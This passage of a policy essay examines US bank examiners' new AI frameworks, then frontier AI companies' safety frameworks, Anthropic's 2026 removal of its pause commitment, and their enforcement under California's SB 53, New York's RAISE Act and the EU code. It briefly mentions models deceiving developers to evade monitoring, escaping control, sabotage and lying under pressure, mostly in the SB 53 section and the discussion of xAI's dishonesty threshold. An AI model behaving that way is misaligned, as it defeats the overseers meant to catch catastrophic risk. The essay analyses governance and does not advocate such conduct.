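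Commenters also disagreed about how probable the harm should be. Some wanted "likely" to mean a chance of at least 51 percent, while others wanted to include any harm that was reasonably foreseeable or could happen under plausible stress. The agencies kept "likely" for unsafe practices and declined to attach a percentage or time limit. They thought requiring anyone to quantify the harm would give a false sense of precision.

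Another worry was that hardly any single failure could materially harm a very large bank. The agencies answered that the threshold falls as a bank's size, complexity and risk increase, and that examiners can look at harm to particular business lines or products. That helps, but it gives examiners back some of the discretion that the rule was supposed to limit. Two examiners could easily disagree about whether a $96 million loss is material to a mortgage business, to the whole bank, or to neither.

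Several commenters asked what the "generally accepted standards of prudent operation" were. The agencies would not publish a list and left the matter to examiners' judgement. The 2011 guidance could regain some force this way, because examiners may look at what well-run banks do, and those banks formed many of their habits under it. But the agencies agreed that a bank doesn't have to adopt best practices, including those that examiners find by comparing it with its peers. They also wrote that departing from the agencies' general safety guidelines is not a violation of law for the purposes of an MRA. Even a clear departure from prudent practice isn't enough for an MRA unless it has done, or could reasonably be expected to do, material harm.

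### The Federal Reserve's absence, and a call for repeal

The Federal Reserve joined the April guidance but not the August rule, which covers only institutions that the OCC and FDIC supervise. A large banking group can face two standards. The OCC must meet the new test before it issues an MRA to JPMorgan Chase's national bank, but the test does not bind the Federal Reserve, which supervises the holding company. The rule also would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank, the agencies' best example, because its federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve.

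The August rule will probably last longer than the April guidance. The three agencies can replace the guidance with a new bulletin, but the OCC and FDIC would need another notice-and-comment rulemaking to restore the old standard for MRAs.

Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reported that in October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism. The senator warned that the limits could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks that AI makes worse.

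Cybersecurity is a hard case for the new test. A bank can run outdated software for years without losing anything, then lose a great deal in a single attack. The OCC and FDIC acknowledge this and say that weaknesses such as unsupported operating systems and poor patching can qualify if the potential harm is severe and likely enough. Examiners could therefore still issue some MRAs about cybersecurity, but they have to justify them before an attack, when the probability is hardest to estimate. AI may also change that probability faster than examiners can gather evidence about it.

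### New documents for examiners

While the agencies were narrowing the grounds for criticism, supervisors kept asking banks about AI. Schroeder (2026) reported in the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that US regulators had been asking banks how they use advanced models, what limits they place on them and how they monitor them. These questions are not requirements, but a bank that expects to be asked how it monitors its AI agents will want to have an answer.

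In February 2026 the Treasury Department issued an AI lexicon and an AI risk management framework for financial services, the first two of six planned resources (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026, *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks*). In September the umbrella group for state banking supervisors published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI. State agencies supervise about 79 percent of US banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). Most of these banks are small, so examiners can use the state materials at many banks below the $30 billion threshold in the federal guidance.

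The OCC issued its own framework on 4 November in a bulletin titled *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, and the bulletin covers ordinary uses such as fraud detection and customer service. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person reviewed and approved it.

The OCC says the framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, so it covers much of what the April guidance left out. It has sixteen components, from human oversight to internal audit, and a sample method for sorting uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC tells examiners to focus on what could go wrong rather than on how advanced the technology is. A simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents.

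Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, goes through the components one by one. Among other things, examiners may consider whether a bank:

- documents what each AI system may do, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person must review or suspend it;
- keeps an inventory that links each use to an owner;
- has a person approve each action, or monitor the system with a practical ability to step in;
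- treats an agent's permissions as something an attacker could exploit;
- can detect a failure, stop the system and carry on with essential business.

The OCC still describes the inventory, named owners, independent testing and role for internal audit found in the 2011 guidance. The main difference is that it now says a bank "may" or "could" do these things, where the 2011 text mostly used "should".

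The disclaimers are also much stronger than in 2011, when the Federal Reserve wrote that the model risk guidance was for banks as well as supervisors. The OCC now says that its framework sets no expectations for banks and that they need not use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026). Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to define a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk they are willing to accept) for it.

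Yet one of the components, in Morrison Foerster's summary, is that the board and senior managers "may establish an SI risk appetite". A cautious compliance officer could read both statements and decide that the bank is safer with a written risk appetite. A page on the subject takes little work, and examiners are unlikely to object to it. Annual validation may have spread in the same way.

The OCC had good reasons to publish the framework anyway. Banks had long complained that the agencies kept their instructions to examiners secret, and a bank that can read those instructions is better able to challenge an examiner who goes beyond them. But a bank that knows what an examiner may ask can also prepare for every question, including ones that matter little to its business. The opinion article *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argues that examiners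 already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely. If so, the framework may affect how examiners organise their questions more than what they can demand.

### How to tell whether banks treat the framework as a requirement

Schroeder wrote that the framework is not legally binding but that banks "typically comply closely with such guidance". That fairly describes how banks treated the 2011 guidance, but it may not hold for the new framework, because an examiner who finds a gap must now show a breach of law or material harm before issuing an MRA. By early December the framework was only a month old, too recent for good evidence of whether banks would comply as closely.

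Better evidence that banks treat the OCC's guidance as binding would come from features that a bank has little reason to adopt on its own, such as organising its AI policy around the OCC's sixteen components or writing a separate risk appetite that the OCC says banks don't need. Counting the banks that follow the guidance would not settle the question, because a sensible bank would keep a list of its AI agents and restrict their access to payments even if the OCC had published nothing.

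Researchers could compare large national banks with state-chartered banks of similar size, which the OCC does not supervise, before and after November 2026. If the national banks adopted these features much faster, the framework would be the likely reason. The comparison would be imperfect, because the state playbook partly overlaps with the framework and consultants sell the same advice to both groups.

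The OCC could reveal more by publishing how many supervisory observations on AI its examiners make each year, how many of them banks act on, and what happens to the banks that decline. If banks acted on 95 of every 100, including expensive ones that their own staff had opposed, observations would seem to work like MRAs. If banks acted on 60, and declining the other 40 had no effect on later ratings or MRAs, the OCC could reasonably say that its disclaimer worked.

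Without those figures, the companies that sell AI to banks may be the first to find out whether the framework is binding in practice. If national banks ask them for evidence on each of the sixteen components, as they asked model vendors for test results under the 2011 guidance, these companies will have to treat the framework as a condition of sale, whatever the OCC expects of the banks.

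## How frontier AI companies' promises took a common form

The FDA can refuse to authorise a device, and the OCC can send its examiners back to a bank. In 2023 no regulator had similar power over frontier AI models, yet the companies that built them began to publish plans, usually called frontier safety frameworks, for testing the models and limiting severe risks. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025. The frameworks have much the same structure, and each company can rewrite its own.

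### The first frameworks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed in 2023 that companies tie their precautions to what their models could do. Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic (2026) later called its promises "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to introduce stricter safeguards.

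Anthropic's rules as they stood in May 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, had four working parts:

1. A capability threshold. One threshold was the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them.
2. Evaluations. Anthropic fully assessed a model that was notably more capable than the last one it had assessed. The trigger was a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of improvements made after training. Testers used versions without safety training, because a model that refuses to answer may hide what it knows.
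3. Safeguards tied to the threshold. If Anthropic could not make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to apply "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3). This meant filters against dangerous requests and answers, and tighter security for the model's weights, the numbers that a thief could copy to run the model.
4. Conditions for stopping. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic's chief executive could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, where security was the problem, delete the weights. It would also pause training of equally capable models until it met the security standard.

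Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out that its model was over the threshold, though it had not established this.

OpenAI's first version rated risk on a scale from low to critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. According to OpenAI, a "Preparedness team" studied and forecast risks and reported to an internal Safety Advisory Group.

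### What governments asked for

Two months before Anthropic's policy appeared, the White House had announced eight voluntary commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list what the companies promised to do:

1. Have insiders and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming.
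2. Share information about risks with governments and one another.
3. Protect unreleased model weights.
4. Reward outsiders who find vulnerabilities.
5. Help people recognise AI-generated content.
6. Report publicly on what their models can do, their limits and their safety.
7. Research risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy.
8. Use AI to help with major problems such as climate change and cancer.

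None of these promises told a company when it should not release a model. The July commitments covered only models more powerful than the best in the industry, so a company behind the leaders could keep releasing models that the commitments didn't cover. The White House fixed this in September by covering new models more powerful than the company's own best. But it set up no way to monitor the promises, and Wang and colleagues found the wording so vague that they had to write their own criteria for deciding whether a company had kept them.

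The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, were much closer to Anthropic's policy. Sixteen companies signed them, and four joined later. Each agreed to publish a framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep it below the thresholds. They could withhold details that were commercially sensitive or would increase the risk.

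The deadline seems to have prompted many of the companies to publish their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), first published three months after the Seoul summit, compared only three frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. But the Seoul commitments carried no penalty for failing to meet them, and six of the twenty signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu, had still published nothing when METR compiled its list of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

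### How the template spread

Governments set the deadline, but companies writing their first framework still needed to know what to put in it. Many modelled theirs on Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. METR made copying easier by collecting the published frameworks and setting matching passages side by side under nine headings. It also offers to help companies that are considering a framework, and has written example drafts. On its page of *Published company policies*, METR describes these drafts as "illustrative only" and not as recommendations, much as the FDA and the OCC disclaim their guidance. Company lawyers writing a first framework will probably still find the drafts useful.

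The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched in July 2023, gave the largest developers a place to compare methods. Microsoft's framework describes it as a channel for sharing best practice. All six members that Wang and colleagues list have published frameworks. But six companies outside that list have too, so the Forum can't be the whole explanation.

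The idea also spread when people changed jobs. Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the first proposals in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its policy a year later. There is less evidence that staff moving between rival companies took the template with them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, but they left before either company had a framework.

### What converged and what stayed vague

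METR counted how many of the twelve frameworks contained each of nine elements in December 2025:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Accountability measures | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
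| Timing of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full ability | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Every company reserved the right to change its framework, and a third of them had no conditions for halting development. Most of the companies focus on the same dangers, mainly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Cohere is an exception, and its framework covers risks such as malware, insecure code and discrimination.

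METR counts generously, crediting a company with an element even if the wording is weak. NVIDIA gets credit for a commitment to halt development because it mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". Microsoft gets the same credit for a much firmer promise to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate.

Many of the key terms are also open to interpretation. Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. Its Safety Advisory Group advises on whether it has done so, but the chief executive or their chosen delegate decides and can accept the remaining risk. Google DeepMind may treat its security as adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. Meta's most serious threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so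 a model might not reach it if it adds nothing to what a rival's model already makes possible.

A promise can set a precise number and still be lenient. xAI's conditions for release include a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure, so a model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would meet that condition.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of the same twelve documents, found the commitments so vague that outsiders would struggle to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it had kept its word. The companies had copied one another's headings much more than one another's best practices. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54 percent, three times the median.

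### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its safety policy with version 3.0. The original version, which PC Gamer quotes, said that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did.

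In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections, but security strong enough to stop hackers working for a state is now only a recommendation. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals on which it will grade itself. An outside expert must review a Risk Report if it covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions.

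Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. Suppose that four competitors have highly capable models and one of them is careless. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic is not in the lead, and the second doesn't apply because of the careless competitor. A pause would also set Anthropic back the most in this kind of race.

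The company's main reason was that risk depends on all developers. If one pauses while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests couldn't prove that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it finished. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few people. It also said that US politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security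 standard without government help.

Williams and Freund report a further reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could have forced it into very expensive safeguards or a pause. That incentive is a good reason to distrust the old policy, but the same concern applies to any framework in which a company judges its own models.

### The critics' case

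Williams and Freund were at first mostly negative about the revision. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. They also thought an actual pause would have been a credible warning, while a Risk Report in which Anthropic admitted a high risk and justified going ahead would attract much less attention. They feared that other companies would weaken their own promises without adding anything in return, and noted that Anthropic would still mostly be "grading its own homework".

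Other critics complained that Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, though the old text did contain exceptions. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The practical change in 2026 was that Anthropic replaced strict safeguards, which it could relax if rivals were careless, with weaker ones that it promises to strengthen only if it has a clear lead or its rivals do more.

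The timing supports the critics. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that its newest model had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold and kept a higher one, for AI that could compress two years of progress into one year. Crossing the old threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing their own goals. However, it had already published a report on sabotage by the new model, even though it had not found that the model crossed the threshold.

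### Revisions at other companies

OpenAI had loosened its promises ten months earlier. In a February 2025 progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called its framework a "living document", and in April it published a new version. According to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025), the company could now change its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would publicly announce any such change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

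OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as having "stronger requirements" for reducing risk. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out that the framework no longer required tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad the company had published an update it was not obliged to write.

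Anthropic had also made smaller changes to its rules when they became inconvenient. In 2024 it admitted finishing a round of evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

### Flexibility against commitment

Companies need to be able to change these documents. In 2023 Anthropic promised a sixfold safety margin between a model's tested abilities and the danger point, then found that its methods could not reliably measure such a margin. Following the text literally would have produced a number its own testers didn't trust. Williams and Freund, whose view of the 2026 revision improved as they studied it, make a similar argument about the promise to pause. Anthropic could have honored the promise and fallen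 behind, left it in place and used the exception when the time came, or dropped it openly. They prefer the last option to a promise the company would not have honored.

But a test that doesn't work is a much stronger reason to change the test than to change what happens when a model fails, which is the part of the promise that protects other people. The maker of the brain-bleed software described earlier also chose its own limit, 90 percent. When its new version scored 89.3 percent, it could not lower the limit without going back to the FDA. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to represent the public interest. The company can publish the new text on the day it takes effect.

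In the formula from Parrillo's study, *s* is zero because a company that rewrites its own framework faces no sanction. That leaves *c*, which here is mostly embarrassment and lost trust. These may be enough to hold a company to a moderately expensive promise. Anthropic says it developed better filters against biological weapons because its policy required them, and it put them into use at reasonable cost. Embarrassment is much less likely to outweigh what a company would lose in a long pause while competitors continue, so the promise to pause was least reliable in the situations where outsiders would have needed it most. Anthropic gave up that promise before it had to choose whether to keep it.

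A company could keep the freedom to revise its policy and still make its promises harder to weaken, for example by announcing changes months in advance or having outsiders review them first. Some revisions have moved in this direction. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, according to the July version's changelog, and one of them let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of any Risk Report. But the company could remove that power in the next version.

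Both companies now cover their legal duties in separate documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a "Frontier Governance Framework" to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including practices that the law does not require and that OpenAI can revise as easily as before.

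## How laws and the EU code made the promises enforceable

California and New York have passed laws that penalise large developers for breaking their published safety frameworks. The European Union sets duties itself and offers developers a voluntary code as one way to meet them. The two approaches differ most when a company rewrites a promise, because it can change its own framework but not the EU's duties.

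### How California arrived at SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of very large models to be able to shut them down completely and to undergo a yearly outside audit. It would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering where people used them.

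Newsom then asked a group of experts for a new approach, and Wiener based SB 53 on their June 2025 report. *SB 53* (2025), the official analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047.

Even so, legislators weakened SB 53 further to satisfy opponents. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed yearly outside audits, which would have started in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. According to the committee's analysis of an earlier version, the auditors would have checked whether developers complied with their own safety protocols. Compliance with those protocols is the main thing SB 53 now enforces, so the audits would have been more useful than their late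 start suggests.

Anthropic supported the bill, and several technology trade groups opposed it or asked for amendments. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature based SB 53 on what companies were already doing. In the statute's findings, archived online in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lawmakers wrote that the major developers had "voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks", but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public.

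SB 53 covers any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The law concerns catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

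The main duties have different deadlines:

- A large developer must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification.
- By the time it releases a new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.
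- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.
- Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

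The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. A developer must also describe how it "approaches" incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". It does not have to adopt any particular standard, but if it writes in its framework that it follows one, it must do so, because violating its own framework is against the law. A medical device maker that declares to the FDA that it conforms to a technical standard is bound in a similar way.

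California law also allows federal guidance to become binding. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal guidance document on incident reporting whose standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead of California's reporting rules. If it does, failing to meet the document's standards violates SB 53, even if the federal agency that wrote them has no power to enforce them.

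The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government stole a frontier model's weights, the developer might have nothing to report until someone used them to hurt people. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

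Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is limited to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that section.

Without auditors, the attorney general will depend partly on employees to find violations. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a serious danger. The legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

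### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The bill barred large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025).

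Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. She wrote that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with a text much closer to California's. The amendment takes effect on 1 January 2027.

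| | SB 53 | RAISE as passed in 2025 | RAISE as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some models trained from these | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| "Large" developer | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Revenue above $500 million |
| Severe harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same as SB 53 |
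| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | No | Yes | No |
| Attorney general can seek an injunction against a developer | No | Yes | No |

Besides the release ban and the larger fines, New York's amendments removed the requirement that developers keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat their tests. They also removed state officials' power to ask for a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Under the 2025 text, stolen model weights could count as a safety incident before anyone was hurt, if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The amended law uses California's narrower definition of a safety incident.

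MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that lawmakers also kept several important provisions of their own, including the 72-hour deadline. New York also requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. This wording gives New York's attorney general a better argument against a framework that is mostly generalities.

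The amendment also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks. The large developers pay for the office through charges. They must also file a statement with it about their ownership and contacts, or pay $1,000 a day. The office can make rules to implement the law, including new reporting and publication requirements.

Hochul's complaint about specificity is partly fair, because the 2025 bill did not explain when a risk becomes unreasonable. But Congress left "reasonable assurance" undefined in the law on medical device cybersecurity, and the FDA filled in the details through guidance. New York's new office could have done the same for "unreasonable risk", but the amendment that created the office also removed that standard.

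### The EU's voluntary code and binding duties

The EU's AI Act has placed binding duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The heaviest apply to providers of models with "systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

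The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, explains how a provider can do this. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) reports that independent experts led the drafting and nearly 1,000 participants contributed. The code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The chairs who wrote the safety chapter call it a "voluntary tool" in the accompanying statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

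The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A company that signs must write a framework, as in California, but the code specifies in more detail what the company must do with it. The company must assess at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. It must also give the Commission's AI Office its framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on the model.

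The code also usually requires independent evaluation. A company can skip it if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find qualified evaluators. But the company still defines its own risk tiers and decides what counts as acceptable, so the EU has not fully solved the problem of companies writing their own standards.

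The code itself creates no binding obligations, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. Providers may sign at any time, and those that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. The FDA gives device makers much the same reason to use recognised standards.

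More than twenty companies had signed the code by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The European Commission adds new signatories to a public list. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Mistral had published no framework under the Seoul commitments, but by signing the code it agreed to write one for any model with systemic risk.

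The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, and fine the provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Providers of models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used these powers against a frontier developer.

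Incident reporting may be an early test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the legal research institute LawAI, says OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks uncertainty about what the reporting duty covers may be part of the reason. The Commission could remove some of that uncertainty by publishing guidance that reads the duty more broadly.

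### What happens when a company rewrites its promise

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU code and sells its models in California, New York and Europe. In its framework, it promises that an independent laboratory will test whether each new frontier model can help with biological weapons before the model is released. In March 2027 the laboratory is running late, so the developer releases its model without the test. In April it changes the promise to outside tests "where appropriate". In June it releases a more capable model that no outsider has tested.

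Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million because the March release breaks the company's framework. The company must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and falsely claiming that the laboratory tested the model would be a second violation. But the law does not let the attorney general take the model off the market.

The March violation still stands after the April rewrite, but the rewrite greatly reduces the legal risk of the June release, as long as the company publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. The company must disclose that no outsider tested the June model, but SB 53 does not require it to arrange a test that its framework no longer promises.

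The company could have put itself in a better position by changing the promise the day before the March release and waiting almost a month to publish the new version. The attorney general might argue that a published promise binds the company until it publishes a replacement, but the statute does not settle the point.

Under New York's law, the company faces a penalty of up to $1 million for March, as a first violation, and again probably nothing for June. The state's new office could require developers to send it their frameworks. It probably couldn't require an outside test, because the only extra requirements the law mentions are reporting and publication.

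Under the 2025 version of RAISE, the rewrite would not have protected the company if the June model posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to block the model. But the state would have had to prove the risk, and the test that the company skipped might have provided the best evidence.

The EU code calls for an outside evaluation in March, and a laboratory's delay is a weak excuse if the company could have hired another. The European Commission can request the company's evidence, test the model itself and order changes. If it finds that the company has violated the AI Act, it can fine the company up to 3 percent of its revenue ($600 million).

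The April rewrite changes little for the company in Europe, because the company cannot rewrite the code or the Act. It could stop following the code and argue that its internal tests are good enough, since the Act does not always require external ones. It would then have to persuade the Commission, much as a device maker using an alternative method has to persuade an FDA reviewer.

### Do these laws reward vague promises?

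If the state can punish a company only for breaking a clear promise, the company has a reason to avoid making clear promises. In California, a developer that promises four weeks of outside testing and allows only three has broken the law, while one that promises to consider outside testing "as appropriate" and does none probably has not.

Companies already wrote this way before they faced penalties. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. It was often unclear who made the final decision. SB 53 gives company lawyers a new reason to keep those phrases. The Assembly committee acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

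A company can also put its cautious promises in the document it files for legal purposes and its ambitious ones in another. OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework shows that companies can divide their promises this way, but not that OpenAI did so for this reason. The ambitious document would still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. But a promise that a company makes sincerely and later drops isn't necessarily a false statement.

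The small fine reduces this problem somewhat, because a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to rewrite its framework to avoid paying $1 million. It may care more about the publicity of a state lawsuit, which the law makes more likely. In the formula from Parrillo's study, SB 53 raises *c*, the cost of the dispute, more than *s*, the sanction, but probably not enough to protect a promise that would cost the company months of sales to keep.

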